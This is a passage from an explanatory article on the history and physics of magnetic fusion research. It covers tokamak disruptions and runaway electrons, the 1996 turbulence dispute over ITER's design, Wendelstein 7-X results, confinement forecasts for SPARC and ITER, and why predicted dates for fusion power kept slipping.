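where B is the magnetic field in tesla. For ITER this is 4.9 per cent. The comparison in the table assumes 2.8 per cent, which leaves a margin but gives up a lot of power. Fusion power at a given temperature rises as the square of the pressure, so a plasma at the limit would produce about three times as much.

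Raising the current relaxes each of these limits except those on the current itself, and it improves H-mode confinement almost in proportion. Designers therefore have good reasons to want a large current, but runaway multiplication grows exponentially with it. A smaller machine with a stronger field helps, because the permitted density depends on the current divided by the square of the radius. SPARC is meant to reach an average density about three times ITER's with 8.7 million amperes. At that current, Granetz's formula still gives a multiplication of 3 × 10⁹, over 100,000 times JET's. *Runaway electron avalanche and macroscopic beam formation* warns that even the 5.5 million amperes of DTT, a tokamak under construction in Italy, could turn a tiny number of fast electrons into a large beam.

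Granetz and colleagues point out that tearing modes have caused disruptions in plasmas far from all three limits, and that some plasmas have exceeded a limit without disrupting.

### An obstacle that everyone had seen

Physicists had known about disruptions for more than a decade when work on TFTR and JET began, whereas nobody had yet identified L-mode. Sokolov described the avalanche of runaway electrons in 1979, and Rosenbluth and Putvinski calculated it for a machine like ITER in 1997, well before ITER's construction began.

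ITER's designers knew about disruptions and included a system to mitigate them. The final design's current is also 6 million amperes lower than the earlier design's, which cuts the multiplication of runaway electrons by a factor of about three million.

But despite the early warning, researchers could not study the problem at full strength. Ratynskaia and colleagues write that large runaway beams are fairly easy to avoid in present machines, where experimenters need a special recipe to make one. In ITER at full current, models suggest that they may be very difficult or impossible to avoid once a disruption happens. A small tokamak can show how the avalanche works, but it cannot reproduce a multiplication of 10¹⁶, so a remedy that works there may fail in ITER.

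### Predicting a disruption

Any remedy for disruptions needs advance warning, and several groups have trained machine-learning programs on the signals that precede them. In 2019 Julian Kates-Harbeck, Alexey Svyatkovskiy and William Tang reported a neural network, trained on data from DIII-D and JET, that could also make useful predictions for a machine absent from its training data. This matters for ITER because such programs learn from examples of disruptions, and ITER must avoid producing many. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and his colleagues reported a program on DIII-D that both forecast tearing modes and adjusted the beam power and the plasma's shape to avoid them.

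Both tests used existing machines, where a missed disruption is usually tolerable. In ITER, one missed disruption at full current could put part of the wall out of use, and a false alarm would end a good pulse and fire the mitigation system unnecessarily.

### Shattered pellets

Mitigation systems inject a large amount of material into the plasma as soon as a disruption seems likely. ASDEX Upgrade and many other tokamaks routinely use a burst of neon gas, according to *Evolution of SPI-induced disruptions in ASDEX Upgrade* (2026). Gas does not penetrate far into a hot plasma, so in 2009 DIII-D's team tried a frozen pellet that shatters just before it enters. ASDEX Upgrade, KSTAR and JET have also tested such systems, and ITER will use one.

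A pellet contains hydrogen and a little neon, and its fragments travel at several hundred metres per second. The neon radiates the plasma's heat evenly over the whole wall, so the divertor receives less. The hydrogen adds electrons that slow down the fast ones. *Reduced kinetic modelling of shattered pellet injection in ASDEX Upgrade* (2024) notes that these goals conflict. More neon spreads the heat better, but it also cools the plasma faster, which strengthens the electric field and leaves more fast electrons.

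Granetz and colleagues calculated that stopping the avalanche by collisions alone needs 4.2 × 10²² electrons per cubic metre. One of ITER's pellets contains 1.85 × 10²⁴ atoms, about 22 times the number of nuclei in the plasma, so reaching that density would take about 19 pellets even if the plasma absorbed everything. Votta and colleagues report that in early simulations enough hydrogen could suppress the runaway electrons, but in later ones very dense hydrogen cooled so much that its electrons rejoined their nuclei, which made the avalanche worse.

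Votta and colleagues simulated the use of pellets in ITER disruptions, including several effects that earlier models left out. In a hydrogen plasma at the full 15 million amperes, with no nuclear reactions, pellets could limit the runaway current to an acceptable level. The best method was to cool the plasma gently with a pure hydrogen pellet, then inject a neon one.

The same method failed in a deuterium-tritium H-mode plasma. The hotter plasma vaporised the hydrogen near its edge, and the resulting cloud drifted outward, driven by the same charge separation that pushes plasma out of a simple ring-shaped magnetic field. The first pellet therefore left hardly any material inside. Several pellets that each contained a little neon worked better, because neon keeps the cloud cool and reduces the drift.

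Tritium also emits fast electrons as it decays, and gamma rays from the radioactive wall knock others loose. In the simulation by Votta and colleagues, pellets could suppress the runaways only when these sources were switched off. When the model included the rapid flattening of the current during the thermal quench, the runaway current fell about tenfold, to below a million amperes in the better cases. Votta and colleagues call this a theoretically viable route. In many of these cases, though, the current would still be well above the target of 150,000 amperes, and the damage would depend on how widely the beam spread over the wall.

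In 2019, experimenters at JET tried another way to protect the wall, injecting pure deuterium into an existing runaway beam. The beam broke up quickly and spread over a wide area, and the heat on the wall was barely measurable. Ratynskaia and colleagues find this "benign" ending promising, but warn that in ITER the leftover electrons could multiply again and form a new beam.

ITER will start with temporary tungsten wall panels so that operators can learn to handle disruptions before they install the expensive water-cooled panels for deuterium and tritium. The fast electrons that caused the most trouble in the simulations came from tritium and a radioactive wall, so they will be absent from the first campaign.

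## Predicting turbulence before the next machine is built, 1990 to 2026

Designers chose ITER's size with formulas fitted to older tokamaks, because nobody could calculate how much heat turbulence would carry out of the plasma. In January 1992 Callen, Carreras and Stambaugh wrote in Physics Today that physicists now understood the large-scale behaviour of tokamak plasmas reasonably well, and that turbulence had become a major challenge. Within three years theorists in Texas and Princeton had used simulations of the turbulence to derive a formula for the heat loss. The formula predicted that ITER would fall far short of its goal.

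### How a temperature gradient drives turbulence

The theorists concentrated on the ion temperature gradient (ITG) instability, which draws energy from the temperature difference between the plasma's hot centre and its cooler edge. *On Phase Transition of ITG Turbulence in the Dimits shift* (2026) still ranks it among the dominant causes of heat loss through the nuclei.

A ripple on the outer side of the ring can make the plasma alternately a little hotter and a little cooler from bottom to top. Because the magnetic field weakens outwards, nuclei drift up or down, and hot ones drift faster. If they drift up, more nuclei arrive at the top of each hot patch than leave it. As in the interchange instability, the charge that builds up pushes the hot patches outwards and the cool patches inwards. The outward flow brings in hotter plasma from nearer the plasma's centre, so the hot patches get hotter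 and the ripple grows. On the inner side of the ring, the same push sends hot patches towards the plasma's centre, where the plasma is already hotter, so the ripple fades.

The ripples that grow first are typically about 20 gyration radii wide, or roughly 6 centimetres for deuterium at 10 keV in a field of 5 tesla. They soon break up into eddies that carry heat outwards.

A weak temperature gradient does not start the process, because nuclei streaming along the field lines mix the hot and cool patches before enough charge can build up. Theorists measure the gradient by

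g = R · (dT/dr) / T

where R is the radius of the ring, T the temperature and dT/dr the drop in temperature per metre towards the edge. The critical gradient is the value of g at which ripples begin to grow. If it is 4, a plasma at 10 keV in a ring 6 metres in radius can lose 6.7 keV per metre before the instability starts. Beyond that point the heat loss rises steeply, so extra heating makes the gradient only slightly steeper. This is one reason why confinement worsens with heating.

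Because g contains the gradient divided by the temperature, doubling the temperature everywhere leaves it unchanged. The threshold therefore fixes only the ratio between temperatures at different depths:

T(inner) = T(outer) · exp(g·d/R)

where d is the distance between the two points. If the ring's radius is three times the tube's, and g stays at 4 over half of the tube's radius, the temperature rises by a factor of 1.9 over that distance. The edge temperature has to come from something else, and whatever lowers it lowers the central temperature in proportion.

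Experiments on JET supported this picture. When a burst cooled the edge, the central temperature responded within a few milliseconds, far faster than heat normally crosses a plasma of that size.

### What a gyrokinetic simulation computes

A computer could in principle follow the particles one by one, but nearly all the computing would go into tracking their circling around magnetic field lines. A deuterium nucleus in a 5-tesla field circles its field line about 38 million times a second, and an eddy lasts for hundreds of those turns.

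A gyrokinetic simulation averages over the circles, replacing each nucleus with a small ring of charge that slides along the field line and drifts slowly across it. Five numbers describe a nucleus, three for the position of the ring's centre and two for the speeds along and around the field line. The program adds up the charge of all the rings, calculates the resulting electric field, works out how this field makes each ring drift, moves the rings a short distance and repeats these steps. Ripples grow, break up and settle into steady turbulence, and the program records the average flow of heat. Repeating the run at other gradients shows how the heat loss depends on g.

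Most simulations cover only a thin bundle of field lines, on the assumption that turbulence depends on local conditions. Even with this simplification, gyrokinetic runs were slow in the 1990s, so theorists often used a faster approximation, the gyrofluid simulation. It tracks density, flow and temperature at each point and ignores the detailed spread of particle speeds. A rule called a closure approximates the effect of that spread.

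### The 1996 dispute over ITER

Kotschenreuther, Dorland and colleagues (1995), in *Quantitative predictions of tokamak energy confinement from first-principles simulations with kinetic effects*, combined the two methods. They used gyrokinetic calculations of when a small ripple starts to grow to find the critical gradient, and gyrofluid simulations of the turbulence to find the heat loss above it. They first tested the model on TFTR, then extended the comparison to JET, JT-60U and DIII-D in a 1996 conference paper, *First Principles Calculations of Tokamak Energy Transport*. In the part of the plasma where the model predicted ITG turbulence, the calculated temperature gradient was on average 1.08 times the measured one, with a scatter of 0.17, which was about as close an agreement as the measurements allowed.

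The model needed the edge temperature as an input. The physics of the edge was too complicated for the group to predict that temperature, but they could estimate how it would change with size. Sheared flows tear eddies apart in the insulating layer at the edge of an H-mode plasma, and the group argued that this works only over a limited number of gyration radii. In seven tokamaks, with rings from 0.6 to 3.1 metres in radius, the layer's width in gyration radii varied by only about a factor of two. JET's layer was 2.5 centimetres thick. ITER's would not be much thicker, although its plasma would be about three times as wide and its nuclei would have to lose their heat across a much larger temperature range. A steeper pressure gradient inside the layer could not compensate, because violent instabilities limit the gradient. The group therefore expected a cool edge and a cool centre, and called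 the implications "unfavorable for ITER".

Kotschenreuther and colleagues compared the plasma to water in a pipe. Most of the flow is turbulent, but a thin layer at the wall determines how fast the water moves, so roughening the wall slows the whole stream. The comparison gave a reason why the condition of a tokamak's wall affects confinement throughout the plasma, as operators already knew it did.

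ITER already had critics. In January 1996 a panel of presidential advisers proposed that the partners cut ITER to about half its estimated cost of 10 billion dollars. In June, in *Build the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor?* (Sessler, Stix and Rosenbluth, 1996), Thomas Stix, who had worked on Princeton's early stellarators, and Andrew Sessler argued against continuing the project, and ITER's chief scientist, Marshall Rosenbluth, defended it. On 6 December the journal Science ran an article by James Glanz headlined "Turbulence May Sink Titanic Reactor".

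Fusion Program Notes' *Media Event* (1996) summarises the article and the reaction to it. William Dorland and Michael Kotschenreuther had been telling ITER scientists since March 1995 that the machine might return no more than a few times its heating power. According to its documents, ITER would ignite and produce 1.5 gigawatts. Dorland said on television that the fuel would be "too cold". Rosenbluth called the theory a remarkable intellectual achievement, while Anne Davies, who ran the American fusion programme, was still fairly confident that ITER would ignite.

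The defenders criticized the model. Geoffrey Cordey, who chaired ITER's expert group on confinement, called its fits to the data "statistically questionable". David Baldwin of General Atomics said that it did not describe heat loss through the electrons and failed for the edge temperature and the density profile. Fusion Power Associates' *FPA Letter to Science* (1996) quoted minutes from October in which the expert group had found that the model "performed no better" than the others it was testing, which predicted adequate performance for ITER. The letter also pointed out that the model derived only the inner part of the plasma from basic physics.

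These objections had some force. *Multi-Mode transport modeling of the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER)* claimed that a rival model matched measured temperatures and densities more closely on average. But a model that takes the edge temperature from experiment can match existing machines well and still be of little use for predicting ITER, whose edge temperature nobody had measured. The replies mostly did not address this problem.

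The American government had already asked a panel to review the design, and Dorland, Kotschenreuther and their Princeton colleague Gregory Hammett served on its physics subpanel. Conn, Baldwin and colleagues (1997), in *Review of the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) Detailed Design Report*, judged the engineering a sound basis for negotiating construction. They expected a Q between about 4 and ignition, and wrote that long-pulse ignition "cannot be assured" but remained a reasonable possibility. They also asked the designers to leave room for about 200 megawatts of heating in case the plasma performed poorly. The bottom of their range was close to what Dorland and Kotschenreuther had predicted.

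### Flows that raise the threshold

The gyrofluid simulations turned out to exaggerate the turbulence. Eddies can generate zonal flows, in which thin layers of plasma move around the tube in alternating directions. These flows run along surfaces of equal temperature, so they carry no heat outwards. But neighbouring layers slide past each other and tear apart the eddies that created the flows.

How strong the flows become depends on how quickly they die away. Rosenbluth, who had defended ITER, and Fred Hinton calculated that without collisions part of a zonal flow never dies away. The surviving fraction is

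0.6h / (1 + 0.6h), with h = √(r/R) / q²

where r is the distance from the centre of the tube and q the safety factor. For a typical point halfway out in DIII-D, with r/R = 0.18 and q = 1.4, about 11 per cent of the flow survives. The closure in the 1994 gyrofluid simulations reduced it to zero.

*Comparisons and physics basis of tokamak transport models and turbulence simulations* (Dimits, Bateman and colleagues, 2000) compares gyrokinetic simulations with the competing models on this same idealised DIII-D plasma. Small ripples began to grow at g = 4, as expected, but between 4 and 6 the turbulence started, generated zonal flows and died out. Steady heat loss began only at about 6, and above that the heat flow rose roughly in proportion to g − 6. Physicists call this increase in the effective threshold the Dimits shift. At g = 6.9, the value in the real plasma, the 1995 model's predecessor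 overestimated the heat conductivity by a factor of 2.7.

The new simulations were open to doubt too, because they sampled the plasma with a limited number of particles, and random noise might have created false zonal flows. Dimits's group varied the number of particles from half a million to 134 million and got the same answer with anything above a million. According to Nevins (1999), in *Summary of "Cyclone" Paper*, Kotschenreuther himself proposed a further check. The team stopped a run and shuffled the particles' contributions, which erased the real pattern and left only the noise. They then lowered the gradient so that new turbulence could not grow, and very little heat flowed from the noise alone. Dorland, Kotschenreuther and Hammett co-authored the paper that corrected their model.

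The error looks smaller when measured by the gradient a plasma reaches at a given heating power, which the older model underestimated by 20 to 33 per cent. But small changes in g have large effects, because the temperature depends on it exponentially. In the example above, raising g from 4 to 6 over half the tube's radius raises the inner temperature by 40 per cent and almost doubles the fusion power, which varies roughly as the square of the temperature.

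For the 1996 ITER design with an edge temperature of 3 keV and 100 megawatts of heating, the correction raised the predicted Q from 5.6 to 13.5. Dimits and colleagues warned that the result still depended heavily on the edge temperature, which, according to the 1997 review, might be below 1.5 keV, "perhaps much less". The prediction also assumed a density 1.5 times the Greenwald limit.

The size of the Dimits shift varies with conditions, so a designer cannot add 2 to every threshold. In the simulations in *Vanishing of Dimits Shift in Realistic Fusion Plasmas with Negative Magnetic Shear* (2024), zonal flows raised the threshold noticeably in ordinary plasmas but by almost nothing when the twist of the field lines increased outwards from the centre. Collisions also weaken the flows.

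### A smaller ITER

The engineering design phase ended in 1998 without a decision to build. The United States withdrew, and the remaining partners asked for a machine costing about half as much. They gave up ignition as the main goal and settled for Q = 10. Cost was the main reason for the change, and the panel of presidential advisers had proposed a cut before the turbulence dispute became public.

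The redesign also happened to address part of the theorists' complaint. If the layer's width depends on the gyration radius, the predicted edge temperature is inversely proportional to the square of the edge density, so lowering the density raises the temperature considerably. A more strongly shaped plasma also tolerates a steeper pressure gradient. Hammett, Dorland and their colleagues estimated each design's edge temperature in three ways, all scaled from a JET plasma with an edge at 2.1 keV. Two used different rules for the layer's width, and the third assumed that shaping raises the pressure limit less than the other two did.

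| | 1996 design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of ring (m) | 8.14 | 6.2 |
| Radius of tube (m) | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Plasma current (million amperes) | 21 | 15 |
| Density as a share of the Greenwald limit | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| Planned fusion power (MW) | 1,500 | 500 |
| Main goal | Ignition | Q = 10 |
| Predicted edge temperature (keV) | 0.2 to 1.5 | 2.1 to 7.4 |

The 1996 estimates could be up to half a keV too low because they left out the pressure just outside the layer. Even allowing for that, the ranges are barely comparable. *Turbulence & Transport in Magnetic Fusion Plasmas*, a set of talks from 2004 that reflects the theorists' side, describes their worries about the original design and calls the later designs significantly better.

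The theorists had been right that the edge controls the centre, and their warning that ignition was uncertain matched the review panel's finding. But they had overestimated the turbulence, for a reason neither side had identified in 1996. The ITER team was right that the model was incomplete and that one model should not decide the project's fate. But its advisers were overconfident when they called the design parameters "well-chosen", because the edge temperature was largely a guess. No experiment can settle what the 1996 machine would have achieved, because nobody built it.

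### Wendelstein 7-X removes one loss and meets another

Stellarators gave physicists a separate test of their heat-loss predictions. Princeton had abandoned stellarators partly because particles trapped in the bumps in the magnetic field can drift out of the plasma. Theorists can calculate this loss because it comes from single-particle orbits and collisions. In an ordinary stellarator it rises steeply with temperature, roughly as temperature to the power 7/2, and would make a reactor unworkable.

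Physicists at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics used computers to search for a field shape in which the trapped particles' drifts nearly cancel. The result was Wendelstein 7-X, a ring 5.5 metres in radius with a plasma tube about half a metre in radius and 50 individually twisted superconducting coils. It started in December 2015 in Greifswald, north-eastern Germany, and cost around a billion dollars, according to Hammett (2015). Its plasma carries almost no current, so it avoids the disruptions that threaten tokamaks.

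In 2021 Craig Beidler and his colleagues reported in Nature that the shape worked. They took the measured temperature and density profiles from the best plasmas of 2017 and 2018 and calculated how much heat a plasma with those profiles would lose by the orbit mechanism in other stellarators of the same size. In stellarators without comparable optimisation, that loss alone would have exceeded the heating power, so they could not have held such a plasma. The comparison does not need a theory of turbulence, because any turbulent loss would have added to the other machines' losses.

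The plasmas were nevertheless much cooler than the designers had hoped. Marc Beurskens and his colleagues reported the same year that in plasmas fuelled with gas, the nuclei at the centre stayed within 0.2 keV of 1.5 keV, while the electrons ranged from 1 to 10 keV. Raising the microwave heating from 1 to 7 megawatts hardly changed the temperature of the nuclei. The microwaves heat electrons, which pass heat on to the nuclei. But ITG turbulence becomes stronger when electrons are hotter than nuclei, so more heating also made the nuclei lose heat faster.

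A steep density gradient weakens ITG turbulence, and the team produced one by firing frozen hydrogen pellets into the centre of the plasma. In 2020 Sergey Bozhenkov and his colleagues reported ion temperatures above 3 keV with 5 megawatts of heating. In the best phases the nuclei lost little more heat than calculated from the optimised orbits, while comparable gas-fuelled plasmas lost about ten times as much. The triple product reached nearly 7 × 10¹⁹ keV·s/m³, then a stellarator record and about a fortieth of what ignition requires, but these phases lasted only a fraction of a second.

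The team later learned to keep the density peaked for longer. On 22 May 2025 it fired about 90 pellets in 43 seconds, timed to match the microwave heating. The plasma exceeded 20 million degrees and peaked at 30 million, or 2.6 keV. The institute announced that the triple product was the highest any machine had sustained for so long, although tokamaks had reached higher values in shorter pulses. In the same campaign the machine ran one plasma for six minutes with 1.8 gigajoules of heating.

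The design calculations had been correct about the loss they covered, but they could not include turbulence because nobody could simulate it in such a complicated field when physicists chose its shape. Gyrokinetic programs can now simulate it, and recent stellarator designs optimise for low turbulence as well as good orbits.

### Forecasts for SPARC and ITER

Forecasts from the standard H-mode formula and from turbulence models agree fairly well on ITER. ITER's planners used the formula, IPB98(y,2), to predict a confinement time of 3.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 14 per cent. This gave a Q between 7 and 13 at 40 megawatts of heating. Predictions from turbulence models, including the Texas and Princeton group's, overlapped that range. In 2024 Nathan Howard and his colleagues calculated ITER's temperature and density profiles directly from gyrokinetic simulations. They found a fusion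 power close to the goal of 500 megawatts, a Q close to the goal of 10, and a confinement time within one standard deviation of the formula's prediction. The simulations still took the conditions at the edge from a separate model.

The range for Q is wide because a burning plasma magnifies errors. If H is the true confinement time divided by the formula's prediction, the plasma loses heat at a rate equal to the outside heating times 1 + Q/5. By the standard formula the stored heat rises as H times that power to the 0.31, and fusion power rises roughly as the square of the stored heat. At fixed outside heating this gives

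Q = k · H² · (1 + Q/5)^0.62

where k is a constant that can be set from ITER's Q of 10 at H = 1. A confinement time 12 per cent too short (H = 0.88) lowers Q to about 6.6, and one 25 per cent too short lowers it to about 4. The true loss would be somewhat greater, because a cooler plasma also produces less fusion power from the same pressure.

Butt and colleagues tested how well formulas fitted to older tokamaks would have predicted newer ones, and found similar shortfalls, 12 to 25 per cent below the classic projections. Part of the difference is a penalty for metal walls, about 10 per cent in their preferred fit. The consequences for SPARC are shown below. The triple product is averaged over the whole plasma, so it is lower than the central value.

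| Formula | Confinement time (s) | Average triple product (keV·s/m³) | Current needed for Q ≈ 11 (million amperes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPB98(y,2) | 0.77 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 8.7 |
| Three quantities, metal wall | 0.68 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 9.6 |
| Four quantities, metal wall | 0.58 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 11.1 |
| Fit to metal-walled machines only | 0.52 | 0.9 × 10²¹ | 11.2 |

SPARC's designers planned for a plasma current of 8.7 million amperes in a 12.2-tesla magnetic field. Raising the current to 9.6 million amperes would lower the safety factor near the plasma's edge to about 3, which is still acceptable. At 11.1 million amperes it would fall to about 2.7, and disruptions would become a serious risk.

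Even the worst of these forecasts leaves SPARC near its official target of a Q above 2. In 2020 Alex Creely and his colleagues calculated that it could meet that target with a confinement time 30 per cent below the standard formula's prediction, almost exactly the shortfall in the last row. If the formula holds, they expected a Q of about 11 and 140 megawatts of fusion power. The same year Pablo Rodriguez-Fernandez and his colleagues used a turbulence model to predict a Q of about 9, and found that Q stayed above 2 under adverse assumptions.

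These calculations assume H-mode. A plasma without H-mode has a cooler edge and therefore a cooler centre. Butt and colleagues cite modelling in which SPARC exceeds Q = 1 without H-mode only if its edge is as good as the best non-H-mode edges in Alcator C-Mod, SPARC's predecessor at MIT.

A cruder check, which fits fusion power to plasma current alone, gives lower figures. Butt and colleagues used the best pulses of JET, TFTR, JT-60U and DIII-D, with the calculated tritium equivalent for machines that burned only deuterium. Their fit is P = 1.20 · I^1.98, with P in megawatts and I in millions of amperes. It gives 87 megawatts for SPARC and about 256 for ITER, a little over half of what their designers expect. Adding the two projections to the data raised the exponent to 2.30, and the new fit matches the projections well because they helped to determine it. The lower figures are weak evidence,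 since the fit ignores the machines' size and field and extrapolates from about 4 million amperes to 15 million. But they show that the official projections assume better performance than the measured trend would give. By either fit, a power plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power needs a current of 20 million amperes or more.

### A plasma that heats itself

None of these formulas is based on data from a plasma heated mainly by its own alpha particles. In JET's record pulse of 1997, at a Q of 0.64, alpha particles supplied about 11 per cent of the heat. At the planned Q of 10 or 11, they would supply about two thirds in ITER and slightly more in SPARC. Conn and colleagues put the start of burning-plasma physics at Q = 5, where alpha particles supply half the heat. No magnetic machine has come near that Q. Laser experiments at the National Ignition Facility have made fuel heat itself,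 but its inertia holds it together for less than a billionth of a second, so these experiments provide no data on confinement by a magnetic field.

Operators can aim a neutral beam or tune a radio wave to place heat where they want it, but alpha particles deposit their heat wherever the plasma is hottest and densest. If turbulence lowers the central temperature, fusion power drops and the plasma loses part of its heating. Alpha particles also heat mainly electrons, so a reactor cannot count on the very hot nuclei that helped TFTR's supershots. At reactor densities, collisions should keep the electrons and nuclei at similar temperatures, which is less favourable than the conditions in the supershots but better than those in Wendelstein 7-X's gas-fuelled plasmas.

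Fast alpha particles may also drive waves. They start at about 13,000 kilometres per second, while magnetic waves travel through ITER's plasma at about 7,000. As the particles slow down, they can move in step with a wave and feed it energy, and a strong wave could throw them out before they have heated the fuel. Researchers detected weak waves driven this way in TFTR. Theorists can calculate when such waves should begin to grow, but it is harder to predict how much damage many of them would do together, as it was for the trapped-ion waves of the 1970s.

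SPARC should provide the first test. In April 2026, Butt and colleagues listed both SPARC and ITER as under construction. Commonwealth Fusion Systems was aiming to start SPARC in 2027, and ITER's deuterium-tritium results are projected for 2039.

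## How much of the delay plasma surprises explain

In 1955 Homi Bhabha predicted fusion electricity by 1975. John Holdren, a physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, that he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. The expected date has slipped by at least 75 years over about 70 years. Plasma surprises are one possible cause. Budget cuts, faulty parts and poor management are others, and their importance changed over time.

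### Surprises and the dates around them

The table compares the forecasts made before and after each surprise. The "years until overcome" run from the time physicists identified the problem to the first experiment that got around it.

| Surprise | Forecast before | Forecast after | Date moved | Years until overcome | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent instabilities, 1950s | Feasibility known by 1955 (Spitzer) | Feasibility known by 1968 (Thonemann) | Later, 13 years | About 7 (1954 to 1961) | Theory and the first machines |
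| ZETA's false neutrons, 1958 | No date | Economics known in 1978 or later (Cockcroft) | Nothing to compare | 4 months to find the error | Better measurement |
| Bohm diffusion, 1958 to 1969 | Electricity by 1975 (Bhabha) | Electricity in 1993 to 2003 (Rose) | Later, 18 to 28 years | 11 | Temperature |
| T-3's good confinement, 1968 | Electricity in 1993 to 2003 (Rose) | First applications in the 1980s (Post) | Earlier | Good news | Machine shape, then better measurement |
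| Trapped-ion instability, feared from about 1970 | Breakeven by the early 1980s (Hirsch) | The same | No | 8 years of doubt; the predicted losses never appeared | Temperature |
| L-mode, about 1980 to 1984 | Demonstration plant by 2000 (US Congress) | ITER burning tritium in 2008, no date for a plant | Later, but budgets also fell | Partly, by H-mode in 1982 | Heating power, then size |
| H-mode, 1982 | Demonstration plant by 2000 (US Congress) | The same | No | Good news | Machine shape and heating power |
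| Disruptions in large tokamaks, known since 1962 | No date depended on them | No date | No | Unsolved at ITER's scale | Size and current |
| Cool edge predicted for ITER, 1995 | Ignition, in a machine finished by 2008 | Q = 10, first plasma in 2016 | Later, mainly over cost | About 6, by redesign | Computer simulation |
| Cool nuclei in Wendelstein 7-X, 2017 to 2018 | No date | No date | No | 2 to 3 for a moment, 7 to 8 for 43 seconds | Heating power |

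Of the plasma surprises, only the first instabilities, Bohm diffusion, and the T-3 results clearly changed a forecast date for fusion power, and T-3 made it earlier. H-mode was the best news of the 1980s, but it did not bring any forecast forward. The official American target was already 2000, and H-mode mostly restored the confinement lost in L-mode.

Few of these problems appeared just because machines got larger. Disruptions became dangerous mainly because tokamaks grew and carried more current, but most of the other surprises came from hotter plasmas, stronger heating or a different magnetic field, which experimenters could produce in a machine of moderate size.

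### What 45 publications said about the wait

The table relies on a few prominent forecasters. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected a wider sample of 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimated the years until fusion. They separated estimates for a first plant feeding the grid from those for a first commercial plant, and fitted a straight line and a curve to each group. According to their summary, the estimated wait for fusion was 19.3 years three decades before the study, 28.3 years two decades before, 27.8 years one decade before and 17.8 years at the time of the study. They concluded that the joke about fusion always being thirty years away was technically wrong.

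These four numbers are points on a curve fitted to the statements about a first plant, not averages of what scientists were saying at the time. The curve peaks at 29.2 years in 2006. The list contains only one such statement from before 2000, a remark from 1989 that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away", so the figure of 19.3 years for 1992 depends almost entirely on that remark. The statements about commercial plants are better evidence that experts became more pessimistic. In the 1980s they ranged from 25 to 40 years, and in 1998 one author wrote that a commercially acceptable product was at least 50 years away.

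In the straight-line fits, the expected wait shrinks by 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and by 4.3 for a commercial one. Neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17). If there were no trend, scatter would produce a slope at least this steep about one time in five or six. One sentence in the paper swaps the two slopes, but the table of results lists them correctly. The curves fit significantly better, but their reliability depends on the statements they are fitted to.

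About a dozen of those statements are versions of the old joke. Takeda and colleagues counted them at face value because they assumed that an author who repeats a number agrees with it. One entry, counted as a 50-year forecast, is a book that F. F. Chen published in 2011 to "dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away". Another entry gives 15 years for a first plant, but its source quotation is about a burning plasma in 2035, a much earlier goal than electricity.

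Forecasts given as a number of years away also hide the slip. Garry McCracken and Peter Stott wrote in a 2005 book that a power plant could be feeding the grid within 30 years, and the 2012 edition has the same 30 years, so the list shows no change even though the date moved from 2035 to 2042. Adding each of the four headline distances to the year of its forecast gives 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. By this reckoning, the expected date slipped by 19 years between 1992 and 2002 and by about 10 in the following decade, then did not change.

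The halt may not last, because company targets lower the recent numbers. Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends*, a 2026 report from the European Union's fusion agency, warns that many of the dates now given for demonstration machines in the 2030s and early 2040s are developers' targets that nobody has independently validated. Takeda also has an interest, having co-founded a fusion engineering company. He acknowledges this in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, where he says the public may now be expecting fusion too soon. In his poll of 4,000 people in Japan, about 27 per cent thought fusion would generate electricity within ten years.

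### Time remaining and time elapsed

Peter Turchi, who has worked in plasma physics for 60 years, offered another rule in *Fusion power's future*, a letter to Physics Today. Turchi (2022) wrote that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20 years old, and so on.

The rule best fits the forecasts from the middle of the record. If the count starts in 1951, the rule gives 20 more years in 1971, or a reactor in 1991, and Post expected fusion to be in full swing by 1990. In 1992 it gives 41 more years, and Takeda's list has a forecast of 40 or 50 years from that year. The rule does not fit the earliest and latest forecasts. Bhabha gave twenty years when the American programme was only four years old, and in 2022, when the programme was 71, Turchi himself put a commercially viable reactor "more than 50 years away".

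Under Turchi's rule, the remaining time always equals the elapsed time, so the predicted date slips by two years every year. From Bhabha to Holdren it slipped by about one year per year. The rule is too pessimistic, but Turchi's explanation for it is useful. He thinks predictions about an immature technology depend more on enthusiasm than on facts, so only the passing of time sets their scale. Engineers used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Those engines improved through frequent, quick tests, but useful fusion experiments may be too large and expensive for that.

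The delay caused by a plasma surprise depended largely on how long the next machine took to build. Princeton resolved its doubts about the tokamak quickly because it could convert Model C in about six months. After the discovery of L-mode, the next step was a machine large enough for a burning plasma, and no government has finished one in the forty years since.

### Spending after the 1970s

Many fusion researchers blame money for this gap. The *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) from ERDA, then the American energy research agency, estimated that a demonstration reactor would cost roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars and, in the reference case, could operate in 1998. It also described a programme, often called "fusion never", that kept spending at its existing level and never led to a reactor. IFP reports that American funding has consistently been below that level since its peak in the 1980s.

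The cuts stopped several machines. Livermore mothballed its Mirror Fusion Test Facility the day after workers completed it, and the government cancelled it in 1986 before it ran any experiments. The Compact Ignition Tokamak, the planned successor to TFTR, was cancelled in 1990, its cheaper replacement in 1991, and a still smaller machine in 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, Congress gave the magnetic fusion programme 40 per cent less for 1996 than the Department of Energy had requested, and told the department to reorganise the programme around the underlying science.

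Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs an American fusion company, told Gizmodo that inadequate funding was what had really crippled fusion. He said many colleagues changed fields when funding was short and never came back, so the community lost practical experience as well as money. He has a reason to say so, since his company needs investors, but the list of cancelled machines supports his claim.

However, TFTR and JET fell short of breakeven with real fuel because the plasma held its heat less well than their designers had planned, not because of a lack of money. Governments paid for both of them and for JT-60, engineers built all three, and the machines ran for years.

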